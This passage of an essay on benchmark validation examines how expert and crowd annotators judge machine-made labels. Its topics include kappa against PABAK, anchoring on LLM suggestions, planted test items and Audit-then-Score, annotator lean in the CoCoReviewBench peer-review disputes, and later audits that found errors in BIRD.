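The comparison isn't exact. The scientists judged every comment, whereas in the students' disputes the authors had objected and explained why. The scientists also had to mark a comment "Not Correct" if they had "any slight doubt", and people differ in how easily they doubt things. The scientists had no training session to agree on a common standard.

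### What experts mean by "incorrect"

A comment can also be wrong in different ways. In *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 sorted the reasons the scientists had written for calling 178 comments incorrect. It classed 65 comments as factual errors, such as a complaint that the paper lacks an experiment it contains, 92 as errors of judgment, such as an unreasonable request, and 21 as unclear. So about half of these comments involved a question on which a second scientist could reasonably have sided with the reviewer.

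Two of the researchers repeated the sorting without seeing GPT-5.5's answers or each other's. They agreed on whether an error was factual with a kappa of 0.70. This suggests that people can agree fairly well about why an expert rejected a comment, but it doesn't show that the expert was right to reject it.

Song and colleagues also used two older datasets whose builders had collected expert judgments more carefully. For ReviewCritique, 40 experienced researchers in language processing labeled every sentence of a review as reliable or deficient and explained each deficiency. Before labeling, they read the paper, all its reviews, the rebuttal and the meta-review. Two of them labeled each paper independently, and a third person who had served as an area chair resolved their disagreements.

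For ReviewScore, 15 graduate students in AI rated the factual premises of each argument in a review on a five-point scale. Each premise's final rating was the median of three students' ratings, and an argument counted as an error if its lowest-rated premise scored below 3. Using the median takes less work than bringing in an adjudicator and limits the influence of one careless student, but it hides disagreement. Ratings of 1, 4 and 4 give the same result as three ratings of 4, even though one student thought the premise was false. Song and colleagues also left out arguments whose lowest rating was exactly 3. This removes some ambiguous cases and makes the remaining labels look more clear-cut than expert opinion is.

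The ReviewCritique protocol is probably the best model for auditing disputes over peer reviews, because its annotators saw the paper and everything both sides had written. But it is expensive, and even its labels are sometimes doubtful. Song and colleagues examined a sample of ReviewCritique errors that their own system had missed and found the expert label questionable in 40% of them. This figure isn't the error rate of the whole dataset, because a good system would be more likely to miss errors whose labels are doubtful.

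### When nearly every label is accepted

In most audits the annotators accept nearly all the labels, and kappa can then be low even when they rarely disagree, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. For example, if two experts each accept 90% of the labels and agree on 90% of them, chance agreement is 82% and kappa is only 0.44.

A common response is to use the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which sets chance agreement at 1/k for k possible labels:

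PABAK = (k × p_o − 1) / (k − 1)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. For a yes-or-no question, the formula simplifies to 2p_o − 1. The next table shows what happens to both measures as the experts become more lenient while agreement stays at 90%.

| Share of labels each expert accepts | Kappa | PABAK | If one rejects a label, chance that the other does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 90% |
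| 80% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 90% | 0.44 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 95% | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0% |

PABAK contains no information beyond the percentage agreement, and it stays at 0.80 in the last row, even though the experts there never reject the same label. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a study of legal simulations, treats a PABAK of 0.70 as strong agreement between its human annotators and its model judge. For a yes-or-no question, two experts who each rejected 7.5% of the labels, and never the same ones, would reach that threshold. Defenders of PABAK say that kappa is unfairly low when experts work with good data, and a low kappa doesn't mean the experts disagree often. *RupeeBias* (2026), for instance, reports only PABAK for a check of translations into Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, because the validators accepted nearly all of them.

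In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, a study of AI agents that carry out scientific research, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to annotate records of the agents' work. The model labeled each step, for example as a hypothesis or a test, and marked the links between steps. Three experts then reviewed the annotations in 25 of the 626 records. Pairs of experts agreed on an average of 92.6% of the annotations, with a kappa of 0.067 and a PABAK of 0.853. Ríos-García and colleagues say the kappa was low because nearly all the annotations were correct, and they take the PABAK as confirmation that disagreements were rare.

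Disagreements were rare, but so were rejections. Of the 433 links that the first two experts both reviewed, the first rejected about 56 and the second rejected 1. They disagreed on 57, so they can't have rejected any of the same links. The pattern was the same for the steps, with about 39 rejections by one expert, 4 by the other and none in common. The first and third experts did share some rejections, with kappas of about 0.2. The model made a mistake in roughly one link in eight if the first expert was right, and in almost none if the second was. A reader can't tell from the 92.6% or the PABAK which of them was right.

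Ríos-García and colleagues also note that the experts agreed with the model (95.7%) more often than with each other (92.6%), and conclude that the model's annotations are about as good as an expert's. But the experts were judging the model's own annotations, so their agreement with the model is the share they accepted. If two experts each accept 95% of the labels and reject different ones, they will agree with the model 95% of the time and with each other 90% of the time, however good or bad the model is.

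Builders would help readers more by publishing how many labels both annotators accepted, how many both rejected, and how many they disagreed on. Readers could then calculate any of these measures from three or four numbers.

### The pull of the machine's answer

High agreement is even less informative if the annotators have seen the machine's answer. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured this anchoring with 410 crowdworkers. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five people tagged each excerpt with whichever of 20 themes applied, such as mistrust or the influence of family.

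A control group worked without help. Other groups saw tags suggested by GPT-4, shown as plain text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or as highlighted answers in the form. Without suggestions, a majority of the five annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's tags on average. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the tags were presented. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to 28–38%.

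Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain text. With Llama 3.1, the score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. The scores rose because the labels changed, not because the models improved. The suggestions also changed what a researcher would conclude about the conversations, because the tag for people who based their decision on data appeared 4 times in the unassisted labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

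The experiment doesn't show that the assisted labels were worse. The task was deliberately ambiguous and had no answer key, so some suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked. Assisted annotators did no worse on a few simple comprehension checks. Crowdworkers may also be easier to sway than subject experts, a question Schroeder and colleagues leave for later work.

Asking annotators "Is this label right?" tends to produce more agreement than asking "What is the right label?", even if seeing the machine's label doesn't bias them. Suppose 60% of the items in a benchmark have one defensible category and the other 40% have two equally good ones. Two careful annotators who choose categories independently will agree on about 80% of the items, and each will match the machine on about 80%. If they only have to approve the machine's choice, and it is always defensible, they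 will approve every label. Approval may well be the fairer measure for a classification step.

Approving the machine's verdict unless there is a clear reason not to is harder to defend for disputes, where "the reviewer was wrong" and "the reviewer was not wrong" can't both be right. Suppose a student can settle 70% of the disputes and the machine got all of those right. A student who gives a verdict before seeing the machine's, and guesses on the remaining 30%, will match the machine on about 85%. A student who sees the machine's verdict first and follows the approval rule will accept 100%. The extra 15 points come entirely from disputes that the student couldn't judge.

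Experts can all approve a rubric and still disagree when they score answers. In a small audit reported in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three annotators trained in grading business-school cases reviewed machine-written grading rubrics and rated every one acceptable or mainly acceptable. When they independently scored the same answers, only 46.7% of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other. The audit covered only ten sets of materials, and approving a rubric is easier than applying one, but the grades were much less consistent than the 100% approval rate alone would suggest.

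### Testing the experts on known answers

Two experts can also agree and both be wrong. To detect this, a builder can hide items with known answers among the real ones. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeepFact* while building a benchmark of claims from "deep research" reports, which are long literature surveys that AI agents write.

The checkers were PhD-level specialists, each of whom proposed six research questions in an area where they had published as first author. An agent wrote a report on each question, and the specialist picked the three reports they felt most confident judging. They then checked a sample of important or risky claims against the literature. The specialists knew that some items were tests they had to pass to receive full pay.

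The researchers made most of the hidden items by changing a real sentence so that it became false, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping an important qualification. Writing an item this way takes much less expertise than checking a claim from scratch, because the writer only has to confirm that the change introduced an error. The true items were narrow claims, such as a single statistic, that the researchers had confirmed in the cited source.

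The specialists judged only 87 of the 143 hidden items in the test set correctly, or 60.8%. Of these items, 120 were altered claims, so a specialist who rejected everything would have scored 84%. If the specialists accepted all 23 true claims, they caught 64 of the 120 planted errors, or 53%. With the same abilities, they would have been right about 87% of the time on the benchmark's ordinary claims, of which Huang and colleagues estimate that 27% are unsupported. The 60.8% therefore mainly measures how often experts notice planted errors. Noticing errors matters more in an audit than recognizing true claims, because an annotator who misses half of the errors will make a benchmark look more accurate than it is.

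### Auditing the benchmark before scoring

Huang and colleagues concluded that experts' first answers shouldn't be final. In their procedure, called Audit-then-Score, an AI agent first checks every claim in the benchmark. If the agent disagrees with an existing label, it must submit its own verdict and evidence. An expert compares this with the existing label and rationale, and changes the label only if the agent's case is stronger. The procedure then scores the agent against the revised labels.

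They ran three rounds of this, with stronger agents each time. The experts' accuracy on the hidden items rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

| Expert's first answer | Agent's answer | Hidden items | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 64 | 64 |
| wrong | right | 40 | 32 |
| right | wrong | 23 | 19 |
| wrong | wrong | 16 | 0 |

The experts accepted most of the agent's good corrections and gave in to a bad one in only 4 of 23 cases. This is much more encouraging than the crowdworker result. But the experts knew the subject, had already committed to an answer, and saw the agent's evidence as well as its verdict. We can't tell from the study which of these mattered most.

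The last row shows the procedure's main weakness. The procedure reopens a label only when the agent disagrees with it, so errors that the expert and the agent share will remain until a better agent is used. The process is also somewhat circular, because the system that Huang and colleagues built helped to revise the labels and then scored best against them. They plan to have experts re-audit the benchmark whenever revisions have changed more than 5% of its verdicts, partly because repeated updates could fit it to the agents' style of reasoning.

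The extra rounds of auditing didn't take very much time. Experts spent more than 400 hours on the whole benchmark. On the test set, the first pass took 65.5% of their time and the three rounds of auditing took the other 34.5%, because each round left fewer claims in dispute.

### What the remedies cost

The cheapest protection against anchoring is to let annotators answer before they see the machine's label. Builders often show the label because they expect it to save time, but in the crowdworker experiment it didn't. Annotators without suggestions took 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with GPT-4's suggestions took between 66 and 79. (The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which explains part of the difference.)

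People overlook things, so never showing them the machine's answer has a drawback too. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that the language-learning company Duolingo built to tag short texts by what they reveal about the speaker, such as age or diet. The tags that the original annotators assigned were nearly always right, but for most attributes they missed a large share of the texts that deserved one, often about half. That share is probably inflated, because Gao and colleagues measured it on a subset in which they deliberately included many disagreements between people and a model, but the model did find real omissions.

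For the revised labels, Gao and colleagues therefore had annotators judge each text before seeing the model's output. This protects their judgment from the model's influence, but doesn't show whether it is good. A senior expert reviewed selected disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The company could afford only one main annotator per language, so Gao and colleagues couldn't properly measure how often two people would agree.

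Measuring the experts' reliability takes a second annotator for at least part of the sample. In the study of *Nature*-family papers, the 27 second readings made up about a quarter of all readings, and so probably took about a quarter of the 469 hours. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) needed less annotator time. One expert labeled 320 chatbot replies to users who had challenged an answer, and a second labeled 100 of the same replies without seeing the first expert's labels or those of a model judge. The experts agreed on 77.5% of labels, with a kappa of 0.58.

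Their study shows why the second set of labels is worth paying for. On the hardest question, whether the chatbot had kept, softened, dropped or replaced its original claim, the judge's kappa with the first expert was 0.52, almost the same as the 0.54 between the two experts. Alnasser and colleagues suggest that the question itself is difficult and the judge isn't especially bad at it. But when both experts chose the same answer, the judge matched it only 44.9% of the time. These should be the clearest cases. The similar kappas hid the fact that the judge was failing on replies that people found easy to classify. (It did much better, at 85.2%, when the four answers were merged into two.)

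A second annotator may also reveal that the categories don't work. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), agreement between a non-expert and a professional annotation team had a kappa of only 0.17, while two leading language models reached 0.60 on the same task. The models' agreement alone would have made the labels look reasonably dependable.

Builders often have annotators discuss their disagreements, which can improve the final labels but makes later agreement harder to interpret. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), the kappa between two experts rose from 0.42 to 0.55 on one question after they discussed their first round of labels and refined the guidelines. They may have come to understand the task better, or just learned each other's habits. A third doctor settled the remaining disagreements. *Evidence Absence Is Not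 Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) sensibly reports agreement from before its two annotators agreed on a final version (94.4% of 250 items, with a kappa of 0.73). They worked from packets without any machine or reference labels.

Of these remedies, only planted items measure whether annotators are right. In the *DeepFact* study, they took up a quarter of each annotator's batch, and the time spent on them produced no new labels. A precise estimate also takes many planted items. An annotator who catches 32 of 40 planted errors has a detection rate of 80%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 64% to 91%.

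The builder can correct the audit result with the same formula used for a model judge. Suppose annotators accept 92% of a benchmark's labels, and planted items show that they accept 98% of correct labels and 50% of wrong ones. The true accuracy is then (0.92 − 0.50) / (0.98 − 0.50), or 87.5%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones.

To test experts who check peer reviews, a benchmark builder could plant some complaints about a "missing" experiment that the paper plainly contains, and others about experiments that really are missing. Disputes about whether an improvement is large enough to matter would be much harder to use this way, because they have no known answer.

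## Did the annotators lean toward the reviewers?

CoCoReviewBench has no known answers for its disputes between reviewers and authors, so when the pipeline and the annotators disagree, nobody can tell directly which is wrong. Weighted by words, the annotators accepted 79.76% of the pipeline's results on accepted papers but only 50.03% on rejected ones. Deng and colleagues think this gap arose because annotators who saw a negative meta-review tended to side with the reviewers when the evidence was unclear.

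The gap is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Under the earlier assumptions (22 of the 50 audited papers rejected, and the same spread in accuracy as in the whole sample), the margin of error is about 21 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 9 to 51 points.

The gap also makes the overall figure depend on which papers the builders chose. If rejected papers supply a share w of the disputed text, overall accuracy is

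(1 − w) × 79.76% + w × 50.03%

The published 66.83% implies that w was about 43%. The same pipeline and annotators would have produced 72% if rejected papers had supplied a quarter of the text, and 57% if they had supplied three quarters. Because the builders balanced their papers by review score, 66.83% applies to their mix of papers, not to any particular conference.

### The builders' argument

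The argument for annotator lean has four premises:

1. The annotators disagreed with the pipeline much more often on rejected papers than on accepted ones.
2. The meta-reviews of those rejected papers were negative, and often gave general reasons without addressing the disputed point.
3. The negative tone drew annotators to the reviewer's side, even when the authors had refuted the criticism.
4. In many of these disputes, the authors were in fact right.

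The builders conclude that the pipeline's true accuracy is higher than the audit suggests.

The first premise is a measurement. The second is plausible because the meta-reviews scored below 3 out of 5 for covering the main disputes. However, the builders don't give separate ratings for rejected papers. The third and fourth rest on two examples. The builders didn't have anyone judge the same disputes without the meta-review, and they don't report asking independent experts who was right.

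The second premise is also a problem for the benchmark. When the meta-review contains no expert ruling, DeepSeek-R1's verdict is only the model's own assessment of the exchange, which the builders wanted to avoid. So the more often the premise holds, the less reason there is to trust the verdicts the argument is meant to defend.

Deng and colleagues partly address this worry. Of the papers with at least five opinions that the pipeline had marked wrong, 73.1% had meta-reviews that averaged 3 or more across four ratings. But that average includes clarity and grounding, and a meta-review can be clear and well grounded and still ignore most of the disputes.

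The models also receive the meta-review as input, both when they identify a dispute and when DeepSeek-R1 decides it. Its tone might sway a model as well as a PhD student. If so, the disagreements suggest that the tone swayed the model less, or that the model gave more weight to the authors' reply.

### Two disputes over rejected papers

In the first example, a reviewer questioned the novelty of a neural network for graphs, arguing that ordinary message-passing networks are also "locally permutation-equivariant". A network is permutation-equivariant if reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, and permutation-invariant if reordering its inputs leaves its outputs unchanged. The authors replied that message-passing networks are equivariant when the whole graph is reordered, but that each local update is invariant. The area chair wrote that all the reviewers recommended rejection,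 mainly because of the paper's clarity and writing.

This example fits the builders' argument well. Standard message-passing networks do combine messages from a node's neighbors without regard to order, so the authors' correction seems right. The meta-review doesn't cover this.

The second example is weaker. In another paper, the authors wrote that they took their settings from earlier papers without tuning them. A reviewer saw this as a further sign that the model wasn't fundamentally different from existing ones. The authors replied that they meant only the general training settings and had tuned the ones specific to their method. The area chair reported that reviewers still found the work incremental compared with an earlier method called SET, and that the two methods performed similarly.

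Here the reviewer misread a sentence, but the area chair relayed the broader objection that the model is not very new. Whether the reviewer was "wrong" depends on whether the label refers to the misreading or to that objection.

The builders' rule that a neutral meta-review favors the reviewer would also lead an unbiased annotator to support the reviewer in the second case and probably in the first. Their rule about misunderstandings would lead to the opposite judgment. The builders don't say which instructions they gave the annotators.

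The choice of examples is also a problem. The builders took both from disputes in rejected papers where the annotators had disagreed with the pipeline, then judged for themselves that the authors were right. Any large audit will contain some cases where the pipeline is right and the annotators are wrong, even if the pipeline is no better than chance and the annotators are unbiased. Suppose the pipeline is right half the time, and the annotators judge 90% of disputes correctly without favoring either side. They will disagree with half of the pipeline's verdicts, and the pipeline will be right in a tenth of those disagreements. With 100 disagreements, the builders would have ten such examples to choose from.

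### How a lean changes the measured accuracy

Consider only the disputes in which the pipeline sides with the author. Let a be the probability that the pipeline is right. Let s be the probability that annotators recognize a right author, and r the probability that they recognize a right reviewer. Annotators can agree with the pipeline in two ways. Either the author is right and they see it, or the reviewer is right and they miss it. So

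agreement = a·s + (1 − a)(1 − r)

Very different situations can produce nearly the same agreement.

| Situation | a | s | r | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good pipeline, strong lean toward reviewers | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Mediocre pipeline, weaker lean | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Coin-tossing pipeline, perfect annotators | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The 50.03% for rejected papers is therefore compatible both with a pipeline that is right 80% of the time and with one that answers at random.

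Solving the equation for a gives

a = (agreement + r − 1) / (s + r − 1)

A builder can use the same correction for a model judge, where 1 − r is the share of wrong labels that the judge accepts. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. The next table shows the pipeline's true accuracy if agreement is 50.03%.

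| Right authors recognized (s) | If r = 0.95 | If r = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 82% | 75% |
| 70% | 69% | 60% |
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 90% | 53% | 43% |

Ordinary carelessness can't explain the low figure. If annotators are as good at recognizing when an author is right as when a reviewer is right, so that s = r, then 50% agreement means 50% accuracy, however many mistakes they make. The builders' explanation works only if most of the mistakes go in one direction.

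The lean would also have to be large to produce the two published figures. If the pipeline is right 80% of the time on both accepted and rejected papers, and r is 0.95 throughout, the annotators would have to recognize 98% of authors who are right in accepted papers but only 61% in rejected ones.

The builders correct for a lean in one direction only. If a negative meta-review draws annotators toward reviewers, a positive one might draw them toward authors, which would make the 79.76% for accepted papers too high. For example, suppose the pipeline is right 70% of the time on both kinds of paper. The published figures would result if annotators agreed with authors who were right 95% of the time and with reviewers who were right 56% of the time on accepted papers, and 69% and 95% of the time on rejected papers. The lean would be strong and would explain the whole gap between accepted and rejected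 papers, but the pipeline's true accuracy would be only about 3 points above the published 66.83%.

If annotators lean toward reviewers, they will agree less with the pipeline's verdicts for authors and more with its verdicts for reviewers. Publishing agreement separately for the two kinds of verdict would help reveal a lean but wouldn't prove it, because a pipeline biased toward authors would produce the same pattern. Its verdicts for authors would often be wrong and its verdicts for reviewers usually right, so even unbiased annotators would agree far more often with its verdicts for reviewers.

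### What it would take to measure s and r

To estimate s and r, a builder needs disputes with known answers, some where the author is right and some where the reviewer is. Planted items can supply the factual disputes. The builder also needs separate estimates for accepted and rejected papers, because the argument depends on annotators behaving differently on the two.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* applies the correction to an easier case, in which a model judged whether two review comments made similar points. The model correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers computed a confidence interval with a cluster bootstrap that also redrew both accuracy rates each time. They note that the method assumes these rates are constant across all pairs. For disputes over papers, that assumption fails if annotators lean one way after a rejection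 and another way after an acceptance.

The correction is also much less precise when annotators lean. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when its denominator, s + r − 1, is small. The denominator was 0.84 for the model that compared comments, but would be 0.55 for annotators with s = 0.60 and r = 0.95. If these annotators accept half of 100 independent verdicts, and the builder estimates s and r from 50 known disputes of each kind, the corrected accuracy is 82%, with a margin of error of about 27 points.

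*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends adapting the mix of known items to narrow the interval. In this example, the best mix is about ten disputes where the author was right for every one where the reviewer was right, because most of the uncertainty comes from s. This reduces the margin only to about 24 points, because 100 verdicts are too few to narrow it further.

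### Explanations that don't need a lean

The pipeline may favor authors. DeepSeek-R1 decides each dispute without seeing the paper, so most of its information about the paper comes from the authors' reply. Its instructions call this reply "the refutation", and its task is to identify which criticisms are incorrect.

One of the builders' own results fits this explanation. Human reviewers agreed less with the opinions that the pipeline had marked wrong than with those it had kept (3.08 against 3.55 out of 5), while GPT-5.2 agreed with the rejected opinions almost as much as with the kept ones (3.80 against 3.89). Deng and colleagues take this as a sign that AI reviewers can reproduce human mistakes. But we would also expect it if many of the rejected opinions were valid criticisms that a strong model could find for itself. GPT-5.2 also covers each subject more thoroughly than a typical human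 reviewer, which may help it match opinions of either kind.

Another possibility is that authors are wrong more often when their papers are rejected. Area chairs reject papers partly because the criticisms hold up, so a rebuttal to those criticisms is less likely to be correct. This could lower the pipeline's accuracy even if it treated every paper the same way.

Suppose the pipeline sides with the author in 85% of disputes where the author is right, and in 35% of disputes where the reviewer is right. If authors of accepted papers are right in 60% of disputes, the share of the pipeline's verdicts for authors that are correct is

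(0.60 × 0.85) / (0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.35) = 78%

If rejected papers' authors are right in only 30% of disputes, the share falls to 51%. These inputs are invented, but they nearly reproduce the published gap, assuming the annotators make no errors and the pipeline behaves the same way on both kinds of paper.

The meta-review may also have given the annotators no basis for a decision, so they had to use some default. The rule about neutral meta-reviews suggests siding with the reviewer, but an annotator could reasonably read a warm recommendation to accept as implicit support for the authors. The rules would then produce a gap between accepted and rejected papers even if annotators followed them carefully.

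### Evidence from outcome bias

Psychologists have studied a similar effect, in which people judge a decision by its outcome. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 undergraduates short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the quality of the decision on a scale from −3 to 3, and the average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

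The students rated the decision higher after a success in 44.3% of the matched pairs of cases and higher after a failure in 9.3%. Many gave equal ratings because they remembered their earlier answer. When the researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count, seven said no and one was unsure. Four said they had ignored it, but all four had given higher ratings after successes.

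*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. Ratings of the decision differed between success and failure by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the physician or the patient had made it. The difference was still 0.64 among people who thought outcomes shouldn't count. So it would not be surprising if a rejection influenced PhD students who meant to judge only the dispute.

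But an effect of this size would probably explain only part of the gap. In the earlier example, the share of right authors whom annotators recognized as right had to fall from 98% to 61%. If each judgment is a normally distributed score with a fixed cutoff, that fall is a shift of about 1.9 standard deviations. A shift of 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations would lower agreement from about 80% to between 69% and 74%, well above 50%. The tasks are very different, so this is only a rough comparison.

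Using the outcome isn't always a mistake, either. Baron and Hershey point out that an outcome is legitimate evidence when it reveals something the decision maker knew and the judge doesn't, so they gave their students all the relevant probabilities. The annotators of CoCoReviewBench may have lacked information that the area chairs had. An area chair who rejects a paper has usually read the full discussion, and may know that a rebuttal was unconvincing without having written it down.

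If reviewers are right in 70% of a group of disputes and a student can't tell who is right in any of them, the student's best guess is always to side with the reviewer. But the student will then miss every case where the author is right, so s is 0 for these disputes, and the audit will count every correct verdict for an author as an error.

### The authors have a lean too

The best evidence of bias in peer review concerns paper authors. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) had 7,740 people rate reviews from the NeurIPS 2022 conference on a 7-point scale. The raters included authors, reviewers, meta-reviewers and outside researchers.

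To see how a review's recommendation affected authors' ratings of it, the researchers matched 418 pairs of reviews, each with one recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection. In each pair, the same author had rated both reviews of the same paper, the reviews were of similar length, and other people's average ratings of them were within a point of each other. The authors rated the favorable review 1.41 points higher on average. They also rated it 1.12 points higher, on a 5-point scale, for how well the reviewer understood the paper. The comparison wasn't randomized, so the reviews may have differed in other ways, but the gap is too large to dismiss easily.

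The result for understanding matters most because authors who dispute a review often say that the reviewer misunderstood them. If they say this more readily about critical reviewers than about supportive ones, their objections are partly a reaction to the score. A pipeline that relies on those objections to find mistaken criticism will inherit some of that bias.

Reviewers, meta-reviewers and outside researchers did not strongly favor either positive or negative reviews. This is mild evidence against the idea that people with no stake in a paper naturally side with its critics. But these raters could read the paper and rated whole reviews, which is easier to do fairly than deciding a technical dispute from a few paragraphs.

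Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomized trial of how a review's length affects its score. They padded ten reviews with repetition and other filler, from an average of 268 words to 755. The 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers in the trial gave the padded versions an average score of 4.29 and the originals 3.73. An annotator might likewise give too much credit to whichever side of a dispute writes more.

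The study also suggests that values of 0.95 for s or r are optimistic. When two people each compared the same two reviews and neither called a tie, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time. If one review really was better and their errors were independent, each person picked it about 82% of the time. Deciding a dispute is a different task, but the r = 0.80 column in the earlier table may be more realistic than the 0.95 column.

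Some benchmarks take their labels mainly from authors' replies. In *PEERISPECT*, Ghorbanpour, Sadeghian and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that checks reviewers' claims against the paper. They tested it on 150 claims, which they labeled by reading the discussion between authors and reviewers. A claim counts as "supported" if the author agrees with it or cites the paper in a way that confirms it, "partially supported" if the author qualifies it, "contradicted" if the author disputes it and refers to evidence in the paper, and "undetermined" if the discussion doesn't resolve the question.

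These labels can lean toward the paper's author, whereas Deng and colleagues see their annotators leaning toward the reviewers. If an author wrongly disputes a valid criticism but cites evidence in the paper, the person labeling the claim may mark it "contradicted" unless they check that evidence. The tool reads only the paper, and its best version matched the labels on 28.7% of the claims. Ghorbanpour and colleagues attribute the mismatches to the vagueness of real reviews, but some may arise because the author's account differs from the paper.

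Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues labeled the same 800 claims twice, once from the authors' replies to reviewers and once from the papers. Among the claims that each set labels supported or not supported, reviewers were wrong in 47% according to the replies and 41% according to the papers, which is only a modest tilt toward authors. The bigger difference is in how many claims the labelers couldn't determine, which was 84 from the replies and 359 from the papers. The replies therefore seem to settle many questions that the papers leave open, but a reader has to take the authors' word for the answers.

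### Experiments that would decide the matter

The simplest test is to give new annotators the paper, the criticism and the reply, but not the meta-review or anything else that shows whether the area chair accepted the paper. The builders could still include any sentence in which the area chair rules on the disputed point, with the overall recommendation removed. If the gap between accepted and rejected papers mostly disappeared, knowing the decision had probably influenced the first annotators. If the gap stayed near 30 points, the pipeline would be the more likely cause.

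A stronger test would vary only the tone of the meta-review. The builders could take disputes that the area chair had not addressed and write two meta-reviews for each, one recommending acceptance and one recommending rejection, neither mentioning the dispute. They would then randomly assign annotators to one version. Each annotator should see a dispute only once, as in the experiment by Aiyer and colleagues, because people who see both versions may remember and repeat their first answer. The builders would need about 95 independent judgments per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share who side with the reviewer.

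This would measure the lean but not show whether the annotators or the pipeline was right. Specialists could settle that by reading the papers for a random sample of the disagreements, without seeing either verdict or the area chair's decision. Even a small sample would be informative. With the strong lean in the first table of this section (a = 0.80, s = 0.60, r = 0.95), the pipeline is right in 63% of disagreements. With a pipeline that labels by coin toss and unbiased annotators who are 90% accurate, it is right in 10%. In a sample of 30, the specialists would side with the pipeline about 19 times in the first case and about 3 times in the second.

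The discussions may supply some known answers, because reviewers sometimes concede a point after reading the rebuttal and authors sometimes withdraw an objection. The builders could show annotators only the part of the exchange before the concession and see how often they choose the right side. People probably concede the clearest points most often, so this test would tend to overestimate how well annotators do on harder disputes.

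### Letting annotators leave a dispute open

DeepSeek-R1 has to judge whether each reviewer was wrong by answering true or false. An "undecidable" label would give the model and the annotators another option when the paper and the discussion don't settle the question.

Suppose the pipeline sides with authors in 100 disputes over rejected papers, and 40 of these cannot be settled. The annotators give all 40 to the reviewers by default and accept 50 of the other 60 verdicts. Measured accuracy is 50%, which looks like guessing. If the annotators could mark the 40 as undecidable, accuracy on the other 60 would be 83%. The builders would also learn that the pipeline had given firm verdicts in 40 disputes without any basis.

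The benchmark could leave undecidable criticisms out of the score, as it already does with subjects that no human reviewer covered. Making such a criticism would then neither raise nor lower an AI reviewer's score.

Annotators may label a dispute undecidable to avoid difficult work, and builders may use the label to remove their pipeline's mistakes. Annotators should therefore have to state what evidence is missing, such as details of an experiment that neither side describes fully. Builders should publish the number of undecidable disputes next to the accuracy, separately for accepted and rejected papers, because accuracy on the remaining disputes will usually rise as more hard ones are excluded.

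## What have later audits found in benchmarks that people had already checked?

Later audits have found many errors in benchmarks of database queries and medical calculations that people had already checked. These errors remained even though an expert can usually settle whether a query or calculation is right, unlike disputes over peer reviews, which often have no clear answer.

BIRD tests whether a system can turn an English question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Each question has a stored query, and a system's answer is marked correct if its query returns the same result. *SALUS* reports a manual review of 200 questions drawn at random from the 1,534 in BIRD's public development set. Two PhD students judged each question independently, and two professors settled their disagreements. They found errors in 68 questions, or 34%, with an exact 95% confidence interval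 of about 27% to 41%.

BIRD's maintainers had meanwhile organized their own review. Five PhD students and engineers from industry led it, using a year of user feedback. The maintainers released an updated version in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 faulty questions were unchanged.

The update may not have lowered the error rate. *SALUS* also describes a program of the same name that looks for wrong labels automatically, and reports its results on the same 200 questions after the update. The program caught 86% of the wrong labels, flagged 9% of the right ones and had an F1 of 0.8429. These figures fit 69 wrong labels out of 200, one more than before. If so, there are 22 errors besides the 47 old ones, and the maintainers either changed those questions without fixing them or introduced new mistakes. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier version was a copy that differed from the official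 one in 103 questions. But the program's estimate for the whole development set also fell only slightly, from about 39% to 37%.

### Why error rates for BIRD run from 7% to 53%

*SALUS* lists three other audits of BIRD, with very different results.

| Audit | How the auditors looked for errors | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | language models flagged queries, then people examined them | 6.9% |
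| *SALUS* | people reviewed 200 random questions | 34% |
| SQLDriller | people looked for errors in the whole development set, to test a program that runs queries on invented data | 50.1% |
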